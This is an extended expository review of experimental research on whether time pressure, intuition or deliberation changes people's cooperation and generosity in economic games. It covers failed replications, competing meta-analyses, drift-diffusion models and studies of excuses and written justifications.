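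Bouwmeester and colleagues examined whether 13 personal characteristics and other factors changed the effect of time pressure on generosity. Only one clearly did when they kept everyone in the analysis. The effect was about 5.5 points lower among people who knew somebody else in the room. That might be worth following up, but with 13 independent comparisons there is about an even chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual threshold by luck.

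Among newcomers who understood the game and met the time requirement, Bouwmeester and colleagues found that time pressure raised contributions by 12.34 points. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that this is the right group to examine, because the problems have to be solved together. But restricting the analysis to this group brings back the selection bias, because it keeps only 213 of the 1,804 hurried participants (12%), against 579 of the 1,792 delayed ones (32%). One laboratory had a single hurried participant left, and another had none. A fair test would check comprehension and experience before assigning anyone to a group, and then set a deadline that nearly everyone can meet.

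### The writing task

The next replication used a different technique. As part of the Social Sciences Replication Project, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments published in those journals between 2010 and 2015. They normally repeated the first study in each paper that reported a significant treatment effect. In Rand, Greene and Nowak's paper, that was the online time-pressure experiment. Camerer and colleagues skipped it, partly because the 21 laboratories were already repeating its companion experiment and partly because they judged its significant result to be due to selection bias.

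Instead they chose the eighth study, in which Rand and colleagues had used a writing task to encourage either intuition or careful reasoning. This design has no time limit, so the argument about excluding slow participants doesn't arise.

Camerer and colleagues collected their data in two stages. The first sample was large enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If that sample did not show the effect, they added people until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. The original authors approved the wording of the materials. Even with both samples combined, the intuition group did not give significantly more. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, records this attempt, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's experiments, and the 21-laboratory study as failures.

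In a 2018 commentary, *Non-naïvety may reduce the effect of intuition manipulations*, Rand again blamed participants' experience with such games. The argument is more plausible here than it was for the students, because the replication team recruited on Mechanical Turk, where several years earlier the median worker had reported playing ten of them. Rand, Greene and Nowak had also reported in 2012 that the writing task affected experienced people less.

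But experience may not be needed to explain the failed replication. Isler and Yilmaz found that writing tasks of this kind did not change how well people reasoned. If the task doesn't make people more intuitive, the replication would have failed whether or not the hypothesis was true, and neither its failure nor the original success shows much about intuition. The replication removes a piece of evidence for the hypothesis but adds little evidence against it.

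### Training people to answer quickly

The best evidence for Rand's view comes from *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* (2017), in which the psychologists Jim Everett, Zach Ingbretsen, Fiery Cushman and Mina Cikara addressed the compliance problem by training people before the game to respond quickly. Hardly anyone missed the deadline, so the researchers didn't have to drop the slow half of the hurried group, and selection bias could not produce a difference. They also dealt with participants who misunderstood the game, and added a comparison group with no time limit. People who had time to deliberate still cooperated less.

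This result is hard to dismiss because the design addresses the most damaging criticism of the 2012 experiments, but it doesn't overturn the 21-laboratory study. One experiment by one team is a much smaller body of evidence, and the two results are compatible if the true effect is small, since the 21-laboratory study couldn't rule out an effect of up to about seven points among people who really did decide quickly. The training itself may also have mattered, because people who have just practised answering quickly may approach the game differently from people facing a ten-second limit for the first time. Testing whether the effect is general would require a replication with the same training in several laboratories.

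Everett and colleagues also varied who benefited. Some participants played with members of their own group and others with members of a competing group. Deliberation lowered cooperation even towards the competing group, although a quick reaction to a rival might be expected to be hostile. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, had reported a similar result for games that the experimenters described in competitive terms.

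Everett and colleagues found that hurried participants were more generous to their rivals than people with time to think were, but even more generous to their own side. They concluded that people may be intuitively cooperative but are not intuitively impartial.

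## What the pooled experiments show about cooperation and giving

By 2020, researchers had run more than 80 experiments in which they varied how much people thought before deciding whether to cooperate. Estimates of the effect of relying more on intuition ranged from a 9-percentage-point decrease in cooperation to a 32-point increase. Most of the experiments were too small to give a clear answer on their own, so several researchers combined their results in meta-analyses.

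The simplest kind of meta-analysis assumes that every experiment measures the same effect and that the results differ only by chance. Each result gets a weight of 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved it. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect also differs between experiments, perhaps because the participants or the techniques differ, and estimates the average of those true effects. The weight of experiment *i* is then

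$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects. Suppose a large experiment has a standard error of 2 points and a small one has a standard error of 8. In the simplest analysis, the large one counts 16 times as much. If *τ* is about 5 points, it counts only three times as much, so a few small experiments with dramatic results can pull the average a long way.

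Researchers usually also report heterogeneity as *I*², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. If *I*² is close to zero, the experiments may all have measured much the same effect. If it is high, they probably measured different effects, and the average may not describe any of them well.

### Cooperation

In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. He separated pure cooperation, where keeping the money always pays best, from strategic cooperation, where cooperating can pay more. Contributing to a one-shot public goods game is pure cooperation. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Returning money is also pure cooperation, but sending it is strategic, because a sender who expects a good return earns more by sending. Promoting intuition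 raised pure cooperation by 17.3% and made no significant difference to strategic cooperation, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts.

The 17.3% is a relative increase, equal to about 6 percentage points when people who hadn't complied are excluded and about 4 points when everyone is included. Standard tests gave no indication of publication bias, but those tests are designed to find missing studies and can't detect bias within the studies. Averaging many experiments cancels out random errors, but if dozens of teams drop the slow people from their hurried groups, the average will be wrong in the same direction as the experiments, however many there are.

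Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and kept all non-compliers in the analysis. They included only one-shot games in which players choose at the same time, and they treated each of the 21 laboratories in the registered replication as a separate experiment. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points, or less than one cent in a game where each player has 40 cents. The effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), but it varied between experiments (*I*² was 62% and *τ* was about 5 points). Taken literally, those figures mean promoting intuition could lower cooperation by 8 points in one experiment and raise it by 12 in another.

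Most of this variation came from six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. The effects in these six were about 15 points larger than those in the time-pressure experiments. Without them, the average effect fell to 1 point and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.076), and *I*² fell to 20%, although they contributed 7% of the observations. Kvarven and colleagues also separately pooled the preregistered studies, in which researchers had committed to a method and analysis in advance. The pooled effect in that set, which includes the positive result of Everett and colleagues, was 0.79 points and not significant.

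### How many people it takes to find a one-point effect

Kvarven and colleagues also calculated how large a single experiment would have to be to detect effects of this size. If *N* people are in two equal groups and contributions have a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 2*σ*/√*N*. The difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true effect *δ* must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for *N* gives

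$$N = \frac{4(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With an assumed standard deviation of 40 points, detecting an effect of 1 point requires 50,176 people. Detecting an effect of 1.8 points, the highest estimate in the alternative analyses without the emotion instructions, requires 15,486.

Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 laboratory study had 211 participants and reported an effect of 15.3 points. According to the formula, a study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 15.4 points or more. If the true effect is 1 point, such a study will reach significance only when chance pushes its estimate to nearly 11 points in either direction. Every significant result would then be at least ten times too large, and about three in ten would have the wrong sign. A researcher who found a significant effect in a sample of a few hundred would learn very little about its size.

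The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the null result. The *p*-value of 0.076 implies a standard error of a little under 0.6 points for the 76 remaining experiments, so even together they had less than an even chance of detecting a 1-point effect. Their result is consistent with no effect, but almost as consistent with an effect of 2 points.

### Rand's reply

In *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, Rand (2019) responded to an early version of this analysis by pooling 91 experiments on pure cooperation, this time including every participant. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 3.1 points. The emotion instructions had a larger effect than the other techniques, but when he removed them, a significant effect of 1.6 points remained (*p* = 0.009). He concluded that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

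Rand blamed the difference between the two analyses on Kvarven and colleagues' decision to leave out games in which players move in turn. They replied that they had added those decisions back, using several versions of his criteria, and never found a significant effect without the emotion instructions.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The *p*-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4 to 2.8 points for Rand's estimate and −0.1 to 2.1 for the other, which largely overlap. Whether the effect is above zero matters a great deal for testing the social heuristics hypothesis, but much less for learning whether thinking makes people selfish, because on either estimate, acting on intuition raises the amount a person with 40 cents gives by less than one cent.

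Rand also repeated his argument that non-compliance and misunderstanding hide a larger effect on people who actually think less. If so, experiments with high compliance should tend to find larger effects, but Kvarven and colleagues found no clear relationship between compliance and effect size. This is only moderate evidence against Rand's argument, since experiments with high and low compliance also differ in other ways.

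### Telling people to use their hearts

The six experiments with emotion instructions are the best evidence for the hypothesis if the instructions work by making people deliberate less, but they are no evidence for it if people are instead acting on a hint about what the researcher hopes to see. A participant told to "use your heart" may take it to mean "be nice", and one told to "use your brain" may take it to mean "don't be a fool with your money". Time pressure doesn't give this kind of hint, because people with ten seconds to decide may guess that the study is about speed but can't easily tell whether the researcher expects hurried people to be kinder or meaner.

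In *Affect and prosocial behavior* (2022), Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues tested the instructions on 1,828 Swedish adults. They told one group that many people connect the heart with good decision-making, then said, "please make your decisions by relying on your heart, rather than your brain". A second group read the same text with heart and brain swapped, and a third got no such instruction. Everyone then played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, both roles in a trust game and a dictator game, and had two chances to give to charity. The researchers repeated the final sentence of the instruction before every game.

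The heart group was more prosocial than the brain group by 0.32 standard deviations on a measure that combined all the games. The difference was significant for every kind of decision except contributions to the public goods game, the game that started the debate. It appeared in gifts to strangers and charities, so the instructions affect altruism as well as cooperation.

Most of the difference came from the instruction to use reason. Compared with people who got no instruction, the brain group was less prosocial by 0.21 standard deviations, while the heart group was more prosocial by only 0.11, a difference that just missed significance. Gärtner and colleagues also asked participants to choose between drawing from a bowl with 9% winning jellybeans and a smaller bowl with 10%. Without instructions, 67% chose the better bowl, compared with 70% in the brain group, a difference that could easily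 be due to chance. Isler and Yilmaz had likewise found that telling people to use reason doesn't improve their reasoning. The instruction to use reason therefore seems to have changed generosity the most and thinking the least, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the instructions work by changing how much people deliberate.

In the same study, a ten-second deadline lowered reasoning scores about three-quarters as much as the instruction to use emotion did. If people cooperate more because they reason less, deadlines should also raise cooperation about three-quarters as much as emotion instructions do. Kvarven and colleagues found that deadlines raise it only about one twenty-fifth as much, so the emotion instructions must affect cooperation in some way besides reducing deliberation.

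Gärtner and colleagues point out that people told to follow their emotions may respond with empathy, and someone who pictures the recipient's disappointment may sincerely want to give more rather than just be acting a part. In that case, the finding would be that feeling for others makes people generous, which could be true whether they feel it quickly or after long thought. Researchers could separate these explanations by using prompts that never mention emotion, reason or intuition. Capraro noted in his 2019 review that he knew of no study that had tried this with decisions about cooperation or giving.

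### Giving when nobody can respond

Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) combined only experiments in which one person divided money with a passive recipient, either another participant or a charity, to avoid the ambiguity of contributions to a common pool. They found 22 papers with 60 experiments and 12,574 participants in 12 countries. The experiments used time pressure, mental load, depletion or priming, and in all of them generosity cost the giver real money.

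Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. If the standard deviation of gifts is 25 percentage points of the available sum, that interval runs from giving about 1.8 points less to giving about 1 point more. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself, and their estimates all lay between −0.034 and 0.021.

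People who relied on intuition gave less in 57% of the experiments and more in 43%. Only 13 of the 60 results were significant, with eight showing less giving and five showing more. That is still more than the three or so expected by chance, which suggests either that the effect really does vary or that some researchers tried several analyses and reported the most striking one.

Fromell and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on the size of the stakes, the country, the kind of participant, or whether the recipient was a charity. Gender didn't clearly matter either, although Rand, Brescoll and colleagues had reported in an earlier, smaller meta-analysis that intuition made women more generous.

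The one partial exception was how the experimenter described the choice. In most dictator games the money starts with the dictator, who may give some away. In a few it starts with the recipient, and the dictator may take some. One theory holds that people acting on intuition tend to leave money where it is, so they should give less in giving games and take less in taking games. Promoting intuition did have a more generous effect in taking games, but the difference was significant only when the analysis compared experiments from different papers as well as experiments within the same paper. Only eight experiments used a taking game. If the result holds up, it would mean that intuition favours the default set by the experimenter rather than generosity or selfishness.

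Fromell and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own, designed to work even if some people are intuitively generous and others intuitively selfish. They reasoned that both kinds of people would have to restrain an impulse when generosity is costly, and that this effort should leave them with less willpower for a later task. They had 198 students at the University of Nottingham make 16 decisions about dividing money. For half of the students, the option that was best for them was worst for the recipient, while for the rest, the same option was best for both. All of them then spent five minutes looking at words such as "red" on a screen and naming the colour of the text, which didn't match the word.

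The students who had faced a conflict averaged 146.2 correct answers, and the others averaged 149.4. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large. It also relies on the theory that using self-control depletes it, which may be false. Perhaps more telling, the students who had faced a conflict rated their choices as much harder and more uncomfortable. They apparently felt torn, so the experiment gives little reason to think that generosity involves no inner conflict. The meta-analysis is much better evidence, but it shows only that restricting deliberation doesn't raise or lower the average gift.

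### Other decisions, and results that run the other way

In 2024 Capraro extended the comparison to several other kinds of social decision. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026), which Capraro co-wrote, summarises what he and other researchers have found by pooling experiments on adults. Several of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

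| Decision | Effect of promoting intuition |
|---|---|
| Cooperating in one-shot games | More cooperation |
| Giving in the dictator game | No reliable effect |
| Trusting a stranger, or repaying trust | No reliable effect |
| Making an offer in the ultimatum game | Higher offers |
| Receiving a low offer in the ultimatum game | More rejections |
| Lying when no particular person loses by it | More lying |
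| Lying when a particular person loses by it | No such increase |
| Judging whether to harm one person directly to save several | More opposition to the harm |
| Judging harm that is a side effect of saving several | No such increase |

In both the ultimatum and dictator games, one person decides how much to offer another, but only in the ultimatum game can the other person retaliate, by rejecting the offer. Intuition raises offers only in the ultimatum game, which suggests that the increase comes more from caution than from kindness. This fits Capraro's theory that people's intuitions protect them from harm. It also means that people who behave more prosocially under time pressure are not necessarily being more altruistic.

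Other pooled evidence casts doubt on at least one of these results. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 results from 14,003 people who judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. With less deliberation, people were slightly more opposed to the harm, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in the dilemmas where the conflict should be strongest.

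In some experiments, deliberation has made people more prosocial. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people cooperated less if they also had to classify musical tones, but the threat of fines made cooperation profitable. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 20 cents and then paid a fine that averaged 50 cents. The computer made half the partners cooperate, so a player who always cooperated broke even before any spending on punishment, while one who always defected lost about 15 cents a round. People without the extra task cooperated more in the second half of the experiment than in the first, but those with the task showed no clear increase. The simplest explanation is that the task kept them from learning that cooperation was more profitable.

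The same players could pay a few cents to fine a partner who had cheated them. Self-interest can't explain why they did, since they would never meet that partner again and got nothing for the money. People given the tone task fined cheats less often. The experiments in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* also fit the view that people need to deliberate before they will pay to punish a defector. These results conflict with the pooled finding that intuition makes people reject low offers, which is also a way of paying to punish someone. The tone task may simply have made people more erratic, since it also made them somewhat more likely to fine partners regardless of what those partners had done.

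In a recent study, Margoni and colleagues had 537 Italian-speaking children aged three to ten play several games for sweets, deciding either within ten seconds or after a ten-second wait. About 95% of the hurried children met the deadline. The researchers combined cooperation, giving, honesty and willingness to accept low offers into one measure of prosociality. Among three-year-olds, the hurried children scored 0.66 higher than those who waited. The gap shrank by about 0.11 with each year of age, which would close it at around nine, and the nine- and ten-year-olds showed no significant difference.

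The gap closed because the children who had to wait were more prosocial at older ages, while the hurried ones scored about the same at every age. Older children seem to have found reasons to be generous even when they had time to think. If they had mainly learned that generosity to anonymous partners doesn't benefit them, those who had to wait should have been more selfish at older ages. The study compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up, so something else about the age groups might explain the pattern. Still, the pattern raises the possibility that deliberation has little effect on adults because they have learned to endorse what they already do by habit.

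### What an average near zero can hide

The meta-analyses rule out a large average effect in either direction, at least for the techniques researchers have used. A few more seconds of thought don't make typical participants noticeably more generous to strangers, or turn them into egoists, as the title *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* might suggest. The evidence is weaker for stronger forms of reflection, because most of these experiments prevent people from thinking for a few seconds, and hardly any get them to think harder than they normally would. An hour spent considering what one owes to others could have an effect that experiments with time limits would not detect.

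An average effect near zero is also compatible with large effects on individuals. If thinking made half of all participants give 10 points more and the other half 10 points less, the average would not change. The spread of contributions would hardly change either. If the shifts were unrelated to what people would otherwise have given, a standard deviation of 40 points would rise to about 41. Heterogeneity between experiments would not increase either, as long as every experiment recruited a similar mix of people. The low *I*² that Kvarven and colleagues found after removing the emotion instructions therefore shows that the average effect was similar across experiments, but it is little evidence that individual participants responded alike.

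There is some evidence of such a split. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, a preregistered study, measured how much weight people normally gave to someone else's payoff relative to their own. Time pressure strengthened the link between that weight and people's choices, so generous people tended to become more generous when rushed, and selfish people more selfish. The effect was small, and in the dictator game it was significant only in a test that assumed its direction in advance. If the effect is real, deliberation makes generous people less generous and selfish people less selfish, and an experiment that compares only averages will miss both changes.

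## Why people respond differently to time for thought

Time pressure may make some people more generous and others more selfish. Gender was one of the first explanations researchers tried for this difference.

### Women and men

Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016), in *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, extended the habit theory from cooperation to giving. Two people who keep handing each other the same ten dollars never get any richer, so they have no financial reason to develop a habit of giving. But a reputation for selfishness can harm people in other ways, and Rand and colleagues argue that it harms women more than men. They cite research suggesting that people are less likely to like, hire or promote women who don't seem caring enough. More women than men should therefore have a habit of giving, which deliberation could then override.

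One meta-analysis pooled 22 dictator-game experiments with 4,366 people, including 13 unpublished experiments by the same researchers. Promoting intuition raised women's gifts by 3.8 percentage points. Men's gifts fell by 2.0 points, a change that just missed statistical significance.

In three of these experiments, participants had rated how well words like "dominant" and "tender" described them. Deliberation reduced giving more among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms than among other women. This fits the theory, because people expect these women to be generous too, but the women may be more willing to drop the habit when they think about it. But all three experiments used writing tasks, which Isler and Yilmaz found don't change how well people reason.

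The gender difference was probably a false positive, since a larger analysis did not confirm it. Researchers later pooled 60 experiments on giving and could compare women with men in 50 of them, with 10,728 participants. Promoting intuition changed women's giving by −0.008 standard deviations and men's by −0.079, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiments that Rand and colleagues had used, leaving out four that deceived participants, women still gave 0.135 standard deviations more when relying on intuition. In the experiments not available to Rand and colleagues, the estimates for women and men were almost identical, at −0.070 and −0.066.

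The small effect among men was statistically significant in the combined data. If the standard deviation of gifts is 25 points, men gave about 2 points less when they relied on intuition. An effect that small is a weak basis for a new theory of gender, especially as men and women did not clearly differ.

### Fast choices and strong preferences

A more promising way to divide people is by how much weight they give to other people's payoffs, which psychologists call social value orientation. They usually measure it by asking people to choose between ways of splitting money with a stranger. Prosocial people give the stranger's payoff a lot of weight, while individualists mostly consider their own.

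*Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* (Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues) pooled eight studies with 5,232 participants. Highly prosocial people cooperated quickly, and highly individualist people defected quickly. People with weaker preferences took longer and made less extreme choices. People may simply decide faster when they have a strong preference, just as someone who hates coffee needs little time to choose tea. The speed of these choices is therefore not enough to conclude that cooperation is intuitive for prosocial people and selfishness is intuitive for individualists.

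Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* by varying how attractive it was to contribute in a public goods game. In groups of four, 175 students made three decisions, in which each unit contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to every group member. If people have a cooperative intuition and need time to become selfish, the faster half should give more than the slower half in all three versions.

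| Return to each player | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Instead, the faster half gave less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. In the middle version, which used the 2012 study's payoffs, the difference between the halves could have been due to chance. Krajbich and colleagues also analysed 70 choices by each of 25 dictators. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other.

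This helps explain why quick deciders were more generous in the 21-laboratory replication. The students there gave more than 60% of their money on average, so contributing was the more popular choice. In a game with a return of 0.3, dropping the late answers would probably have made it look as if deciding quickly made people more selfish instead.

People also make more mistakes when they decide quickly. In a standard public goods game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, so any mistake they make looks like generosity. *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018) uses a game in which a selfish player does best by contributing a certain amount above zero. Some other contributions leave both the player and the rest of the group worse off. Recalde and colleagues counted these as mistakes, because neither a selfish nor a generous person has reason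 to choose them.

Fast deciders gave more than slow ones in a version of the game where the contribution that earned a player the most was below the midpoint of the range, and less in a version where it was above. Slow deciders adjusted to the payoffs, while fast deciders gave about the same in both versions and made more mistakes. The results were similar when Recalde and colleagues imposed time pressure or a delay, so randomly assigning people to these conditions doesn't prevent mistakes from being misread as generosity or selfishness.

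### How a choice builds up

Time pressure could affect generous and selfish people differently even if neither group switches between an intuitive system and a deliberative one. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) explains how this could happen using a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first developed to study memory and perception.

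Suppose a woman has to choose between a selfish option and a generous one. She starts with a lean towards one of them, perhaps because she usually prefers that kind of option. As she looks at the payoffs, she picks up small pieces of evidence, some favouring one option and some the other, and keeps a running total. When the total reaches an upper threshold she chooses the selfish option, and when it reaches a lower threshold she chooses the generous one. If *R* is the running total, each step is

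$$R_{t+1} = R_t + v + s_t.$$

Here *v* is the drift, meaning how strongly the evidence favours the selfish option on average, and *s* is random noise. The generous threshold is at 0 and the selfish one is at *a*, so a person with no initial lean starts halfway between them, at *a*/2. When the drift is strong in either direction, the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold quickly, so strong preferences produce fast choices.

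Time pressure moves the thresholds closer together, so people decide on less evidence. If the steps are very small and the noise has variance *σ*² per unit of time, a person who starts at *R*₀ chooses the selfish option with probability

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2vR_0/\sigma^2}}{1-e^{-2va/\sigma^2}}.$$

A person whose evidence mildly favours the selfish option (*v* = 0.25, *σ* = 1) chooses selfishly 62% of the time if she starts with no lean and the thresholds are 2 units apart. Moving the thresholds to 1 unit apart lowers this to 56%, because noise has more influence on her choice. But if she starts 0.25 units closer to the selfish threshold, the same change raises her rate of selfish choices from 74% to 79%, because her lean covers more of the distance to a decision and she has less time to gather evidence that might outweigh it. For someone who leans towards generosity, time pressure makes selfish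 choices less likely.

This explanation assumes that the lean stays the same size when the thresholds move. If it shrank in proportion, the woman in the example would choose selfishly less often under time pressure, 68% of the time. Chen and Krajbich fitted the model only to choices without a time limit, so they did not test whether leans stay the same size when people hurry.

### Generous people in a hurry

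Chen and Krajbich tested the idea on 102 people in the United States and Germany, who each made 200 decisions about sharing money. In one, they could take 95 points and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. They had two seconds for some decisions, had to wait ten seconds before others, and had unlimited time for the rest.

To measure how much each person cared about inequality, Chen and Krajbich assumed that people value an option at

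$$U = u_d - \beta(u_d - u_r),$$

where *u*_d is the chooser's payoff and *u*_r the other person's. The larger *β* is, the more a person dislikes being ahead. In the example, someone is indifferent when 95 − 77*β* equals 85 − 64*β*, which makes *β* about 0.77. Anyone with a higher value would choose the generous option.

Chen and Krajbich divided participants by the choices they made with unlimited time. Under time pressure, the prosocial group became more prosocial and the selfish group more selfish. After a delay, the selfish group became less selfish, and the prosocial group seemed to become slightly less prosocial, though this could have been chance. Similarly, people whom the model estimated to start with a lean towards generosity when they had unlimited time tended to be more generous under pressure than after a delay. Gender didn't predict who was more generous under pressure, as 43%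 of the women and 48% of the men were.

The effect of time pressure is the more convincing part of the result. When researchers pick out people who made unusually selfish choices on one set of decisions, some will have been more selfish than usual by chance and will look more moderate on the next set. This could account for some of the moderation after a delay, but it can't explain why people became more extreme under time pressure, since chance would make them look more moderate there too.

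Even very short deadlines don't seem to make people in general more selfish. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, participants took about 0.9 seconds on average under high time pressure and 3.7 seconds under low time pressure. In the first study, they made generous choices 36.5% of the time under high pressure and 41.1% under low pressure, but neither of two replications found the same drop. These results count against the proposal that people are selfish at first and become cooperative given slightly more time.

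If the drift-diffusion account is right, more time changes how much people rely on their initial leaning, but not what they care about. With unlimited time and widely spaced thresholds, a person's choice depends almost entirely on the drift rate, *v*. A new argument or a vivid description of the recipient might change *v* itself, but experiments that vary only the time limit can't show how much.

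### Changing one's mind

The two-response experiments by Bago and colleagues measure more directly how often extra thought changes a choice. After their first dictator experiment, they ran six more with the dictator game, a two-player public goods game and the ultimatum game. They counted rejecting an unfair ultimatum offer as prosocial because it punishes someone else's selfishness at a cost, although a participant might also reject it out of anger.

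In the last three experiments, Bago and colleagues shortened the deadline for the first answer to two or three seconds, gave participants a harder pattern to remember and made everyone wait at least ten seconds before answering again. The results below combine the trials from all seven experiments.

| Game | Same answer twice | Changed to prosocial | Changed to selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator (3 experiments) | 84.4% | 9.6% | 6.1% |
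| Ultimatum (2) | 85.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Public goods (2) | 78.5% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| All seven | 83.1% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

People kept their first answer about five times in six. Those first answers weren't random clicks, since between 77% and 97% of people, depending on the experiment, chose the prosocial option when it also paid them the most. Only 15% of final selfish choices had started out as prosocial, and 19% of final prosocial choices had started out as selfish. This doesn't fit the self-control view or the habit theory, which both suggest that people first give one kind of answer and then correct it.

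When people did change their minds, the direction depended on the game. In both public goods experiments, more people switched to keeping their money than to contributing it, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. In all three dictator experiments, more switched to the fairer split than to the selfish one. This counts against Capraro's earlier theory, which predicts the opposite, and against the claim that women are generous by habit and selfish on reflection. Across those experiments, women changed to the fairer split in 158 trials and to the selfish one in 93.

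In the first four experiments, participants rated how hard each decision was, and they rated their first choice as harder when they later changed it. This fits the drift-diffusion account, since extra time should matter most when the options are nearly tied. But people who face a close choice twice will sometimes answer differently without having thought any harder. So although people changed their answers in 17% of trials, deliberation probably changed their minds less often than that.

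### Finding an excuse

Deliberation may affect how people justify a choice more than it affects the choice itself, a possibility that Bago and colleagues allow for. This could matter a great deal in everyday life, where who will benefit and by how much is often less clear than in a dictator game.

Dana, Weber and Kuang showed in 2007 that people take advantage of uncertainty about how their choices affect others. Participants could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own payoffs. The $6 option might be worse for the other person or better for both of them, and they could find out for free by clicking a button, but many didn't. When the payoffs were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

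This result has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled later experiments of this kind and found that about 40% of people avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else. People who chose to find out were more generous than people who received the information automatically. Part of the effect may therefore arise because selfish people are more likely to stay ignorant, as well as because ignorance gives people an excuse.

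People can also use risk as an excuse not to give. In a 2016 study, Christine Exley had people choose between certain amounts of money and gambles, with the money going either to themselves or to a charity. They treated risk to the charity's money much like risk to their own when they didn't have to trade one off against the other. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to risk in the charity's money and less averse to risk in their own. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval found in 2020 that people used ambiguity, where the odds are unknown, in the same way.

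These experiments show that people use excuses, but not whether excuses take time to think up. Valdesolo and DeSteno tested this more directly in 2008. Participants could take a short, easy task and leave a long, tedious one for someone else, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Those who took the easy task judged their behaviour to be fairer than observers did when they watched someone else do the same thing. But those who had to remember a string of digits while judging themselves were as critical as the observers, so people apparently needed to think to excuse themselves.

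If so, extra thought could make people feel better about being selfish without making them more selfish. Valdesolo and DeSteno measured how fair people thought their choice was after they had made it, so the result doesn't show that people with more time would take the easy task more often. The evidence on mental load comes from one experiment and is much weaker than the evidence on avoiding information.

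### Having to give a reason

People might find it harder to rely on excuses when they have to write them down. In *Delaying and motivating decisions in the (Bully) dictator game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2023), 1,022 Americans divided 60 cents with another person. One group could decide at once, a second had to wait 40 seconds, and a third had to wait 40 seconds and explain their choice in at least 40 characters. In half of the games, the dictator (the person dividing the money) started with all of it. In the other half, each player started with 30 cents, and the dictator could give some to the other person or take some from them.

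| Average amount the dictator ended up with | No delay | Delay only | Delay and written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator starts with 60 cents | 36.1 cents | 35.3 cents | 33.6 cents |
| Both start with 30 cents | 34.5 cents | 33.3 cents | 30.8 cents |

Waiting made no significant difference in either version. When both players started with 30 cents, people who had to write a reason ended up with significantly less than people who only waited, and took less than a cent on average from the other person. When the dictator started with everything, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In a regression that combined both versions, people who had to write a reason took significantly less than those who could decide at once.

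Bilancini and colleagues suggest that looking for a reason makes people think about what they or others consider right. Earlier experiments also found more cooperation when people had to give reasons for their contributions to a public goods game. But participants may also have been generous because they expected the researchers to read their reasons and would have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted the money. Telling some participants that they could delete their reasons before anyone saw them would help to separate these explanations.

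People also have few good excuses for being selfish in an ordinary dictator game, which may be why writing a reason makes them more generous. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's version, the other person's payoffs are hidden unless the dictator clicks a button, so a dictator who didn't click could truthfully write that she didn't know the $6 option would hurt anyone. If writing a reason works by making people notice that they have no good excuse, it should have less effect in this version, unless people also have to explain why they didn't click.

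## Whether deliberation makes concern more impartial

People who have to write down a reason take less for themselves, but this doesn't show whom they favour. Researchers can test that by offering at least two possible recipients and measuring how the gap between what each receives changes. That gap can change independently of the total given. In Everett and colleagues' study, hurried participants gave more to everyone but favoured their own side.

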